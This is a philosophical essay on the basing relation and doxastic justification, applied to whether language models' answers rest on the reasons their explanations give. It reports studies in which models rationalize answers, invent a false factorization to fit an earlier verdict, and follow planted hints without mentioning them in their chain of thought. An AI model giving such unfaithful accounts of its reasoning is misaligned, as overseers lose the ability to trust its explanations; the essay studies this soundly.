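# Propositional and Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation for Language Model Answers

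## Having good reasons and believing because of them

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the basing relation is the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. It matters because a person can have excellent reasons for a belief but hold it for different, worse ones. A similar problem arises with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can give a correct answer and a good argument for it, but the argument may have played no part in producing the answer.

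Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, at the trial of a Mr Mansour. Both have paid close attention throughout, so both have good reason to believe that Mansour is guilty. Both come to believe it, and he is guilty. But Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Turri concludes that Miss Knowit knows that Mansour is guilty and Miss Not does not, and few readers will disagree. The jurors have the same evidence and the same true belief, but only Miss Knowit's belief is based on the evidence.

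Epistemologists say that a person has propositional justification when she has good enough reasons for a proposition, whether or not she believes it or believes it for those reasons. Both jurors have this, but only Miss Knowit also has doxastic justification (from the Greek *doxa*, belief), which means that she believes the proposition in a justified way. In an example from Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has justification to believe that Simon is probably home even if the thought never occurs to her. Writers use different terms for the distinction. Roderick Firth drew it in 1978 with the word "warrant", Alvin Goldman wrote in 1979 of *ex ante* and *ex post* justification, and others contrast a justifiable belief with a justified one.

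On the definitions that Silva and Oliveira set out, a person S has propositional justification to believe p if and only if S has sufficient epistemic reasons to believe p. An epistemic reason is one that bears on whether p is true, and not, say, on whether believing p would be pleasant. S has a doxastically justified belief in p if and only if

1. S has propositional justification to believe p,
2. S believes p, and
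3. an appropriate connection holds between S's belief and those sufficient reasons.

Miss Not meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Most epistemologists take the connection in the third condition to be the basing relation. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a reason as standing in this relation to a belief if and only if it is a reason for which the person holds the belief. Such a reason is a basis of the belief, whether it is good or bad. Miss Not's belief is based on Mansour's looks, which are poor evidence of murder.

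This gives the usual formula, that doxastic justification is propositional justification plus proper basing. Turri finds versions of it in the work of half a dozen epistemologists, including John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, who remark that one "could have a good reason at one's disposal but never make the connection". Not all of them include the word "proper", which is there because someone can start from excellent premises and reach the conclusion by an absurd rule of inference. Turri goes further and argues that the formula explains the two notions in the wrong order. The formula also leaves open what basing is. Some philosophers hold that the reason must cause the belief, others that the believer must judge the reason to be good, and there are several ways to combine or loosen these requirements.

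### What produced a belief and what keeps it in place

Saying that Miss Knowit believes Mansour is guilty "because of" the evidence may describe how she came to believe it or why she believes it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining reason, the kind that explains why she believes it now, to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. The rope need not have lifted the plant into position, but the plant would fall if the rope were cut.

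What first produced a belief often differs from what supports it now. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it. One view is that the forgotten evidence is still the basis of the belief. Others have the intuition that nobody can be justified in a belief for which she has no reason left. They look for a present reason, such as the person's feeling of sureness together with the good record of such feelings.

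A person can also acquire a belief first and base it on a good reason later. Suppose the evidence against Mansour includes his fingerprints on the weapon and the testimony of several eyewitnesses. A week after the verdict, Miss Not reviews her notes on this evidence, and from then on she would give up her belief if the evidence collapsed, whatever she thought of Mansour's face. Her belief was badly based at first but is now well based. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of work on the reasons for which people believe things, rejects the theory that only the original cause of a belief counts, because people gain new bases for old beliefs and lose the ones they had. An explanation that arrives late may therefore give a reason that now sustains the belief, even if the person acquired that reason too late for it to have produced the belief.

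Giving reasons for a belief can also mean either explaining it or rationalizing it. An explanation identifies what caused the belief or what sustains it. Rationalizing, in the everyday sense, means offering considerations that make the belief look reasonable, whether or not they played any part in it. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains her beliefs but is not her reason for holding them. Bobby, by contrast, believes something for a reason, though a terrible one. He expects to meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie predicted it.

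If a journalist asks Miss Not on the day of the verdict why she thinks Mansour is guilty, and she cites the fingerprints, she is rationalizing. Her reply contains a good argument for his guilt but a false account of why she believes he is guilty. When Miss Knowit cites the same fingerprints, she gives what philosophers call a rationalizing explanation, which presents the belief as reasonable from her point of view and also explains why she holds it.

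Miss Not need not be lying about her reasons, because a person can be sincere about them and still be wrong. Silva and Oliveira describe Jonathan Schaffer's thought experiment about a "debasing demon", which makes people form beliefs by blind guesswork while leaving them with the impression that they followed the evidence. We can accept the point about sincerity without taking the demon seriously.

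### How a model comes to write an answer and an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how the network computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The system picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

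In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a network predicts the next token after "The cat sat on the". The network first converts each token into a long list of numbers that reflects only that token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention then mixes in information from earlier positions, so the numbers for "sat" may come to reflect that "cat" was the subject. The network uses the final numbers at the last position to compute the probabilities of "mat", "banana" and every other possible next token. The numbers it computes while processing a particular text are its activations. They differ from its weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

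Text that a model has already produced is therefore part of the input for everything it writes next. A factorization can influence an answer only if the model writes it before the answer, and even then it may not. Millière and Buckner point out that when a person works on paper, the output of one step is a key part of the input to the next, but that this is not necessarily so when a model writes out its steps.

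In one of the three arrangements of answer and explanation that matter most, the model writes a chain of thought, which is text in the form of reasoning steps, and then gives its answer. According to Millière and Buckner, the most advanced models learn to do this in a special stage of training, and it enables them to solve problems with too many serial steps for a single pass through the network.

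In another arrangement, the model answers first and gives its reasons later in the same reply or in response to a follow-up question. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that answering the follow-up question is simply another execution of the model, with no grounded relation to the process that produced the original answer. It is another execution, but it doesn't follow that the two are unrelated. As long as the answer stays in the same conversation, attention gives the later computation access to numbers computed at earlier positions, including the position from which the answer came. The explanation could therefore, in principle, draw on the state that produced the answer. Whether any explanation does so has to be tested by experiment.

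In the remaining arrangement, the model writes a chain of thought that the user never sees, and the user gets the answer and a separate, shorter summary of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) excluded OpenAI's reasoning models from its experiments because the company had never shown their reasoning traces. A summary may misreport the hidden reasoning, and even an accurate summary may describe reasoning that did nothing to produce the answer.

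*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows the second arrangement in answers about prime numbers. Zhang and colleagues gave the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of questions, one of which asked whether each of 500 randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Across all three sets, the first token was Yes or No in 98.40% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.67% of GPT-4's, so the verdict nearly always came before any working. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as the factorization, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 divides 9677. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the model generated the false factorization to be consistent with the verdict already in its context.

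### Text, content and internal state

Arguments about models tend to confuse different meanings of "explanation". The word can refer to the written text, such as the string "91 = 7 × 13" on a screen, or to the content that the text states, the proposition that 91 is the product of 7 and 13. It can also refer to an internal state that carries this content, a pattern in the model's activations, if such a state exists. The text has a place in the order of tokens and the state has a place in the order of computation, but the content has no date. So "the explanation came after the answer" can be true of the text and false of the state.

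Epistemologists have an older, similar dispute about whether people's reasons for their beliefs are mental states or the propositions and facts those states are about. *Epistemic Reasons II* presents the case for each side. "John believes it rained because the streets are wet" seems to cite a fact about the streets as his reason. But if the streets are dry, there is no such fact, which suggests that his reason is instead his belief that they are wet. Both sides agree that whenever someone has a reason of her own, she is in some mental state that represents it. Similarly, whichever side is right, the content 7 × 13 can be the reason for a model's answer only if something in the process that led to the answer represented it.

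To find out whether an internal state represents a factorization, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Showing that the model relies on it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor with the others held fixed. They cite experiments in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Researchers would need a similar result for an internal representation of 7 × 13 before they could conclude that it produced an answer.

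We shouldn't expect a model's written explanation to match its internal state word for word. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation is highly parallel and distributed, so any step-by-step narrative must compress it and select from it. If that is right, an explanation can leave out a good deal and still report something that mattered to the answer.

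### What "belief of a model" means

It is controversial whether models have beliefs, as jurors do. Here, "belief of a model" is a working label for a fairly stable internal state or disposition that leads a model to answer as if something were true, and it implies nothing about consciousness. The label is deliberately loose because philosophers who are open to the idea look for beliefs in different places. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations would be in its weights, and its occurrent ones, those active at a given moment, in its activations. Interpretationists think that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs best explain, so for them the inside of the network is not directly relevant.

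A belief in this sense must be fairly stable, so a model that answers "not prime" to one phrasing of a question and "prime" to the next has no belief on the matter. Millière and Buckner report that this kind of instability across prompts is one of the main reasons for doubting that models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have robust internal representations of the world, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether they have the dispositions to act that belief also requires.

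Some philosophers deny that language models have beliefs or draw inferences. Any claim about the reasons on which a model bases its answer is therefore conditional on the model having beliefs or similar states. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) holds that models' outputs systematically lack proper basing.

### Four ways to the answer that 91 is not prime

Suppose a model answers that 91 is not prime and cites 7 × 13. Unlike the factorization of 9677, this one is correct, and it proves the answer. The reason is therefore a good one, but its connection to the answer is uncertain and could take at least four forms.

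- Case A: the model writes the factorization first and the answer second, and the answer depends on the written factorization.
- Case B: the user has remarked that 91 is not prime. The model answers "not prime" because of the remark, and then writes the factorization.
- Case C: the model writes the factorization first, but its internal state had already fixed the answer through something else, say a stored association between 91 and "not prime". The factorization did nothing.
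- Case D: an internal state representing the factorization produces the answer, and the text that reports the factorization comes afterwards.

Cases A and C can yield the same transcript, word for word, and so can B and D if the user makes the same remark in both. Checking the arithmetic doesn't distinguish the cases, because it is right every time. A and C differ in what happens if we replace the written factorization with a wrong or irrelevant line and hold everything else fixed. The answer is liable to change in case A but stays the same in case C.

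Most users probably assume Case A when they read a chain of thought. A result from Zhang and colleagues gives it some support. When they added "Let's think step by step" to their questions about primes, the error rate fell from over half to 10% or less, so writing the steps first seems to have helped. But every number in that set was prime, so a weaker tendency to answer "No" would have produced the same improvement. The result therefore does not show that the answers depended on the steps.

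Something like case C seems to occur. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports evidence that instruction-tuned models, those with extra training to follow instructions, often determine their answer before they generate any chain of thought. This pre-commitment isn't enough to make a case C, because the answer may still have been based on the reason that the model later wrote down. If an internal representation of 7 × 13 fixed the answer in advance, the answer depended on the content of the factorization, even though writing it out had no effect.

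The answer in case B may still rest on a decent reason, because a user's remark is testimony, and testimony can be a decent reason to believe something about a number. The fault is that the text gives a factorization in support of an answer that was based on the user's remark. The parallel with Miss Not is imperfect. She had the trial evidence in mind all along and failed to use it, whereas the model may have had only the ability to produce a factorization when it answered, so it is less clear that the model had the good reason at all. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) study a similar case in multiple-choice tests with a planted hint. Models may shift their answer towards the hinted option and write a chain of thought that rationalizes it without mentioning the hint. The reasoning in those tests comes before the final answer, so the problem in case B can also arise when the explanation comes first.

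Case D resembles a juror who reasons silently from the fingerprints to Mansour's guilt, announces her verdict, and only then gives her reasons. The explanation comes too late to have produced the answer, but it correctly describes what did. The range of such cases depends on how much a network can work out before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot test in a single step whether a number is prime, unless some widely held conjectures about computation are false. That limit applies only to numbers above a certain size, so it may not apply to a number as small as 91.

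## The causal view of basing

On the most natural account of basing, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps to cause or causally sustain the belief. The simple version, which Bondy (2017) gives in *Epistemic basing relation*, treats this condition as sufficient too. The account concerns only the link between the belief and the reason. As Korcz (1997) points out in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, one can accept it without accepting a causal theory of what makes a reason good. A bad reason, such as a fortune cookie's message, can cause a belief as effectively as a good one, such as a fingerprint.

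### Why a basis should be a cause

On the causal view, Miss Not's belief that Mansour is guilty is not based on the fingerprints, because they neither produced the belief nor kept it in place. She would have thought him innocent on the same evidence if he had had a kinder face, and she would still have thought him guilty if the fingerprints had been someone else's. Her belief depends on his looks, so she is right only by luck.

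Many epistemologists treat the causal view as the default, but Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, complains that nobody has argued for it clearly. His own argument starts from the idea that reasons make a difference. Suppose we think a juror believes the defendant is guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony, and then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether she believes it or how strongly. We would conclude that the testimony was not her reason.

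Turri's next premise is that basing is not a brute fact. Butch, a master butcher, can tell the weight of a slab of meat to within a pound by looking at it. He sees a slab on a scale that reads 25 pounds, and he can also tell by eye that it weighs about 25 pounds. He forms his belief for only one of these reasons, and something must explain why it was that one. A causal link between that reason and the belief would explain this. It would also explain why the reason makes a difference to the belief, since causes make a difference to their effects. Turri argues that no rival theory proposed so far explains both, so causation belongs to the best explanation.

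Turri acknowledges gaps in the argument. He finds it obvious that basing is not brute but doesn't know how to argue for it. He also leaves aside beliefs with two causes, each sufficient on its own, where removing either one seems to make no difference. Still, anyone who thinks that a reason can be a basis without causing anything has to say what else makes it the person's reason. Keith Lehrer's story of a lawyer whose good evidence causes nothing is the best-known attempt to show that such a basis is possible.

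The causal view also makes sense of why we explain a belief by citing its basis. "Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the fingerprints" works the same way as "the bridge collapsed because of a structural fault". If an engineer tells us the fault made no difference to the collapse, we drop the explanation.

### Moser's definition

Paul Moser's definition, from 1989, adds a requirement to the simple version. For Moser, S's belief that P is based on a justifying reason Q if and only if two things together sustain the belief in a non-deviant way:

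1. S's believing or assenting to Q, and
2. S's associating P with Q.

The definition includes "non-deviant" because a reason can cause a belief in a strange way. For example, seeing a friend might startle someone into spilling hot tea on her leg, which leads her to believe that her leg hurts. "Justifying" limits the definition to good reasons, so it doesn't cover the case of Bobby and his fortune cookie.

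The association condition requires S to be directly aware that the evidence supports P. This awareness must also dispose her to turn her attention to this evidence if she attends only to her evidence for P. The awareness need not be in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to being aware of one's thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty". S also need not have the awareness now, as long as she once had it and still has the disposition.

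The condition separates a reason that someone appreciates as a reason from a state that merely causes her to believe something. Korcz objects that the condition is too strong. Someone may believe that the sun has spots because she read it in an astronomy textbook, and realize only later that her belief had also rested all along on the assumption that the textbook was reliable. Korcz also imagines a bar that feeds its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. A customer who reliably responds to such messages might know that the bar sells pretzels without ever being aware of his reason. We may doubt that the customer knows this. The textbook case is harder to dismiss, because many of people's ordinary beliefs rest on background assumptions they have never noticed.

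The condition is awkward to apply to a language model. It is unclear what would count as a network being directly aware that one thing supports another, and a belief in the working sense doesn't require such awareness. The disposition is easier to check. We could ask the model for its evidence that 91 is not prime and see whether it produces 7 × 13. But it might well do so in all four of the 91 cases, including case B, where the user's remark caused the answer. A model can give a good reason when asked, even if it answered for a different reason. So for models, we have to rely mostly on the causal part of the definition.

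### Forgotten evidence

For Moser, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason sustains the belief. A causal theorist could instead require only that the reason helped to produce the belief. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, call the first view the causal sustaining account and the second the causal history account.

The main argument for the history account is based on forgotten evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alvin Goldman for it. People seem justified in believing that tigers are native to Asia even if they have forgotten their evidence. The forgotten evidence cannot be sustaining the belief, so if a justified belief needs a basis, the basis seems to be whatever originally produced the belief.

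But the history account gives the wrong answer when people change their reasons for a belief. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone concludes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from two premises: he was a revolutionary, and all great poets are revolutionaries. Later she sees that this inference is invalid, but by then she also believes that every winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. She has never stopped believing that Neruda was a great poet, and she still accepts both of the old premises, but they are no longer her reason. On a pure history account they would be her reason forever, because nothing can remove them from the belief's past. In *Believing for Reasons*, Jewell (2015) makes the related point that we can change the reasons for which we believe something, but not how we came to believe it.

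Bondy and Carter find the sustaining account more plausible on its face, although they allow that a forgotten reason might still help to explain a belief if the person has never rejected it. The sustaining account does seem better, but its defenders need to explain how someone can justifiably believe that tigers live in Asia after forgetting her reasons for believing it. They can look for a present reason, such as a feeling of sureness, or they can say that the belief was well based when she formed it and that memory can preserve a belief's justification after its basis has gone. The second reply is more believable, since hardly anyone consults her feelings before saying that tigers live in Asia.

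Case C contains something like forgotten evidence. Suppose the model's training data included many texts that factorize 91, and training on them left weights that favour "not prime", although nothing in the network represents 7 × 13 when the user asks the question. The factorization in those texts might count as a basis of the answer on the history account, but it would not on the sustaining account. Even a history theorist should hesitate to count it, because the person who learned about tigers once held that belief for a reason, whereas training adjusts a network to predict its texts whether or not they contain good reasons.

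### McCain's interventionist account

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, gives a more exact version of the causal view that is easy to turn into experiments. He adopts James Woodward's idea that X causes Y if and only if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in a stable way in at least some circumstances. The intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it alone sets the value of X, replacing X's usual causes, and that it can affect Y only through X.

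McCain needs two more specific notions:

- X is a **direct cause** of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some intervention on X would change Y while we hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value.
- X is an **actual cause** of Y if X's having the value it has made a difference to Y's having the value it has. To test this, we change X while holding fixed the direct causes of Y that lie off the path from X to Y. We may hold them at their actual values, or at other values that would have left Y as it was.

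McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with a fire. Someone plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but a short circuit in the wiring makes a spark that starts a fire. In this technical sense the device is a direct cause of the fire, because if there were no spark, whether a fire started would depend on whether the device worked. It is not an actual cause, because it contributed nothing to this fire. The spark is both a direct and an actual cause. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, because it acts only by making the spark, and if we hold the spark fixed, changing the wiring makes no difference to the fire.

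Let R be a set of S's mental states that justifies believing p. On McCain's account, S's belief that p is based on R at time t, in the way that doxastic justification requires, if and only if at t

1. each reason in R is a direct cause of S's believing p,
2. each reason in R is an actual cause of S's believing p, and
3. S would still believe p if we set all the other direct causes of the belief to zero and left R as it is.

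McCain requires only the first two conditions for basing in general, which includes basing on bad reasons. In this general sense, Miss Not bases her belief on Mansour's looks. If she would have ignored the fingerprints no matter what he looked like, the fingerprints don't meet even the first condition.

The third condition is for beliefs with mixed causes. In Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, a student called Barry has done exceptionally well in his papers and exams but believes that he will get an A because he hopes so. McCain's character Sally, by contrast, has both good reasons for a belief and a strong wish that it be true, and either would be enough to make her believe it. She would still believe it without her reasons, so a simple counterfactual test would imply that they play no causal role. McCain's test avoids this mistake by first removing the wish, which leaves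 her belief in place. If we then removed her reasons too, she would stop believing. Since her reasons are also sufficient without the wish, the belief is based on them. McCain welcomes this result because dubious influences probably play some part in a great many of our beliefs.

The reference to a time allows a belief to be based on one thing when someone forms it and on another later, as happened when Miss Not reviewed her notes. It also puts McCain on the sustaining side of the dispute about tigers, because a reason that S has entirely forgotten is no longer among her mental states and so cannot be a member of R.

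### Sally's inferences and a long chain of thought

Requiring direct causes has a drawback, which McCain illustrates with another example. Sally believes p and believes that if p then q, so she infers q. She also believes that if q then t, so she infers t. If we hold fixed her belief that q and her belief that if q then t, changing her belief that p will not affect whether she believes t. Her belief that p is therefore not a direct cause of her belief that t. So on McCain's account, basing is not transitive. Her belief that t is based on q, and her belief that q is based on p, but her belief that t is not based on p.

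This is strange, because if someone asked Sally why she believes t, she might well begin with p. Marshall Swain's definition of basing has a clause that counts every reason in such a chain as a basis. McCain replies that Sally's belief that t still depends on p for its justification. It is well held only if her belief that q is well held, which in turn requires that she base that belief on her reasons for q. This is a good reply about justification, but it leaves p out of the reasons for which Sally believes t. The appeal to direct causes does, however, give McCain a quick way to exclude deviant routes. The sight of the friend is not a basis for the belief about the leg, because the scald comes between them in the causal chain. Jewell argues that the appeal to direct causes still fails to solve the problem of deviance.

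A looser notion of directness might keep the whole chain. The introduction to *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, Syndicate's symposium on McCain's 2014 book, first describes evidence as directly causing a belief when no evidentially irrelevant mental state comes between them. Sally's belief in q is relevant to t, so p would count as a direct cause. But the next sentence rules out any intermediate mental state, and only this stricter reading fits McCain's conditions.

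Suppose that a model reasons as follows before it answers. Any number below 100 that is not prime has a prime factor below 10. The primes 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91. But 7 × 13 = 91. So 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself. So 91 is not prime. If each step affects the answer only through later steps, then on McCain's account only the last step or two before the answer can be bases. Adding an obvious line after the factorization would then stop the factorization from being a basis, which is hard to accept. The account's verdict also depends on how finely we divide the reasoning, since we could treat the factorization and the obvious line as a single reason. McCain lets our purposes guide the choice of variables, but this doesn't tell us where one reason ends and the next begins.

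An answer reached through a long chain of thought would then be based on very few of its steps. But if a model makes a mistake in the third of forty steps and everything afterwards depends on it, the answer is badly supported even though it is not based on the third step, and someone who checks only the answer's bases will miss the error.

A network may also differ from Sally in how its steps are connected. Attention allows an early line to affect the answer directly, not only through the lines in between. We can test whether it does by changing the early line, keeping all the later ones word for word, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the early line affected it directly.

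### The four cases on the causal view

In case A the answer depends on the written factorization, so the causal view counts the answer as based on it. Strictly speaking, only the internal state that forms when the model processes the written line can be the basis, because the line itself, like Miss Knowit's notebook, is not a mental state. The text causes that internal state, which in turn causes the answer.

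In case B, the basis is the user's remark. The factorization was not in the text, and we are supposing that it played no causal role in the network when the model answered.

In case C the factorization comes before the stated answer but, by stipulation, never affects it, so it is not a basis either. Settling on the answer early would not by itself rule out basing, because McCain's conditions apply at a particular time. A factorization that the model writes after settling on an answer could begin to support that answer before the model states it. The factorization and whatever first fixed the answer would then work together, like Sally's reasons and her wish.

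The internal state that represents 7 × 13 in case D can be a basis of the answer, even though the text that reports it comes later.

Case D shows that an answer may be based on a reason that the model states only afterward. The later explanation cannot have caused the answer, because a model computes each token only from the tokens before it. But the reason can exist outside that text, and in case D the network was already using it. A factorization written before the answer could have caused it, but case C shows that it need not have.

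### Explanations that support the next answer

An explanation that comes too late to affect one answer may still affect a later one. Suppose that in case B the user asks, "Are you sure?" The conversation now contains 7 × 13 = 91, so when the model repeats that 91 is not prime, its second answer may depend on that factorization. The model would then be like Miss Not after she reviewed her notes. A belief in the working sense can be a disposition to answer in a certain way, so text in the context can sustain it even though nothing can change the answer already given.

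This may look circular, since the answer led to the factorization and the factorization now supports the answer. McCain considers a similar worry about a crossword. Sally believes that one-across is "acidic" partly because she believes that one-down is "airplane", and vice versa. He compares the two beliefs to playing cards that hold each other up. The model's case is easier because the first answer, the factorization and the second answer come at different times, and each causes only what follows it.

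However, the model's first answer is also in the context, and the model may repeat it simply to be consistent, rather than because of the factorization. To separate these explanations, we could leave the first answer in place, replace the factorization with an irrelevant sentence, and ask again. Even if a factorization does sustain the answer, it is a bad basis if it is false. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is 13 × 745, which is false but could have sustained later denials that 9677 is prime.

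### Which intervention would settle the question

On the causal view, we test whether an answer is based on the reason in its explanation by changing the content of that reason wherever it is present, in the text or in the model's activations, when the model answers. The order of the text doesn't settle the question. If the factorization is in the text before the answer, we can replace it with a wrong or irrelevant line. If the model may also represent it internally, as in case D, we have to alter the activations that represent 7 × 13 before the model produces the answer. In both cases, we hold everything else fixed, including the user's remark.

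If the answer changes, the factorization made a difference. If it doesn't change, the factorization may still have played a part, because the remark might have been enough by itself, as Sally's wish was. So we should remove the remark and run the test again. The second test also checks McCain's third condition, that the reason be sufficient without the other causes.

If the answer changes only in the second test, the factorization may have been contributing alongside the remark from the start, or it may have started contributing only once the remark was gone. McCain refers readers to Woodward for cases in which one cause pre-empts another. Under Woodward's definition, a change in the probability of an effect also counts, and we can check for one because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. If the factorization was already contributing, altering it while the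 remark is still there should usually lower the probability of "not prime", even if that remains the most likely answer. The drop may be too small to detect when the remark has already pushed the probability close to 1.

The harder problem is to edit only the intended information. An edit that removes 7 × 13 from the activations may also damage other information the network represents about 91, and the answer may change for that reason. Researchers would have to compare it with edits of similar size to unrelated information about the number. Experimenting on the later explanation instead would not avoid the problem, because changing that text doesn't affect the original answer or its causes.

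## When a reason causes a belief in the wrong way

A belief may disappear when we take away a reason, even if it wasn't based on that reason. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, suddenly seeing Sylvia rattles him, and he spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this kind of causal connection a deviant causal chain.

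The case refutes the claim that a belief is based on every reason that causes it. It does not refute the claim that a basis must be a cause, because Plantinga's belief that his leg hurts is based on the pain, which does cause it. The case also shows the limits of counterfactual tests. If he had not believed that he saw Sylvia, he would not have believed that his leg hurt, but the first belief is not the basis of the second. So an intervention may show that a factorization affected a model's answer and still leave open whether it did so as a reason.

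### Attempts to exclude deviant chains

McCain's requirement that a reason cause the belief directly excludes this case, but it also excludes the early steps of a long argument. Other philosophers have looked for a fault in the causal chain other than its length.

Turri proposes that R is among your reasons for a belief if and only if R's causing the belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances, such as taking experience at face value or inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q" (modus ponens). Individual links in Plantinga's chain may manifest such traits, since he trusts what he sees and feels, but the chain as a whole does not, because he has no habit of concluding that his leg hurts when he sees Sylvia.

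Ye replies with a case in which there is such a habit. Whenever Joe believes that he is late for class, he runs, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. He therefore has a stable disposition to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing that he is running. Turri could answer that the habit isn't a cognitive one, because it includes the running. Ye thinks that this would rule out too much, since ordinary inferences also pass through physical events in the brain. But she seems to overlook that events in the brain are how Joe makes an inference, whereas running to class is a separate action. Turri would still have to explain which habits are cognitive, which is most of what we wanted to know.

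Titus and Carter offer another counterexample in *What the Tortoise Should Do*. A drug makes people believe that running is the best pastime for their health. Someone takes it because she believes it will make her a committed runner, and her new belief shows her focus and determination. This example is less convincing than Joe's case, because determination is not a habit of forming beliefs.

Ye's own account concerns why a causal chain occurs, not what it passes through. On her definition, a person's belief that p is based on R if and only if R causes the belief and does so because she believes that R supports p. In Ye's analogy, pressing a computer mouse's button triggers movement on the screen, but it has that effect because of the engineers' work. Similarly, the fingerprints trigger Miss Knowit's belief that Mansour is guilty, and they do so because she believes that fingerprints are evidence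 of guilt. Plantinga's belief that his leg hurts isn't based on seeing Sylvia, because he doesn't think that seeing her supports it.

Ye rejects the simpler view that a belief is based on a reason whenever the reason and the belief about support each help to cause it. Suppose a woman thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices the perspiration. Both thoughts helped to cause her belief that she is perspiring, but it isn't based on the heat of the room.

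However, a small change to this example also creates a problem for Ye's definition. Suppose the woman dreads perspiring in public, and the thought of the hot room excites her only because she believes that heat is evidence of perspiring. This belief about support then explains why the thought of the heat leads her to believe she is perspiring, as Ye requires. But the thought still produces the belief by exciting her and making her sweat. Ye's definition therefore also seems to need a clause that excludes deviant causal chains.

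Neta tries to close this kind of gap in *Basing Is Conjuring*. He describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog just as her friend Adede calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede's judgment about dogs, but the remark makes her notice the dog and reminds her what the breed looks like. The remark partly explains why she believes the dog is a Chinese Crested, but her reason for believing it is the dog's appearance.

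To find out what makes the difference, Neta uses Donald Davidson's story of a climber who wants to let his companion fall. The wish makes the climber so nervous that he trembles and loses hold of the rope, so it causes him to let go but isn't his reason for doing so. To rule out such cases, it isn't enough to require that the climber regard a link between his wish and his letting go as justifying what he does, because he may have the wrong link in mind. Even if he has the right one in mind, the nervous episode may have caused him to regard it that way.

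Neta therefore reverses the order of explanation. On his account, a person bases a belief on a reason when she points, in thought, to the link between them as one that justifies the belief, and the reason explains the belief in virtue of her doing so. He compares this to pronouncing a couple husband and wife, which creates the relation it describes. The person need not be able to say what her reason is, or even think it is a good one.

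This excludes the climber, whose trembling would have loosened his grip whatever he thought about it. But the account now relies on "in virtue of" where Moser's definition relied on "non-deviant", and the new phrase isn't much clearer. Laws and customs give a pronouncement the power to marry people, but it is hard to see what would give a thought about a link the power to create that link. Titus and Carter add, about a later version of the account, that a person might have a blind disposition to form the belief whenever she has both the reason and the required thought about it.

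### Taking a premise to support a conclusion

Ye and Neta both require the believer to have some view of how the reason bears on the belief. Paul Boghossian similarly holds that in any inference, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition.

One argument for it comes from another part of So-Hyun's story. Suppose an eminent statistician assures her that her evidence, taken as a whole, does not support the conclusion that the dog is a Chinese Crested. She has no new doubt about any piece of her evidence and no new evidence about the dog, but her belief is no longer justified. This makes sense if her belief depended on her taking the evidence to support it.

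It is harder to explain what taking is. If it is a further belief, an infinite regress seems to follow. A reasoner who believes that 91 = 7 × 13 and concludes that 91 is not prime would also have to believe that the factorization supports this conclusion. But if the first belief wasn't enough to make her draw the conclusion for that reason, it is unclear why two would be. She would have to take the two together to support the conclusion, which requires a third belief, and so on. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument, and every extra premise that Achilles gives him, but never has to draw the conclusion.

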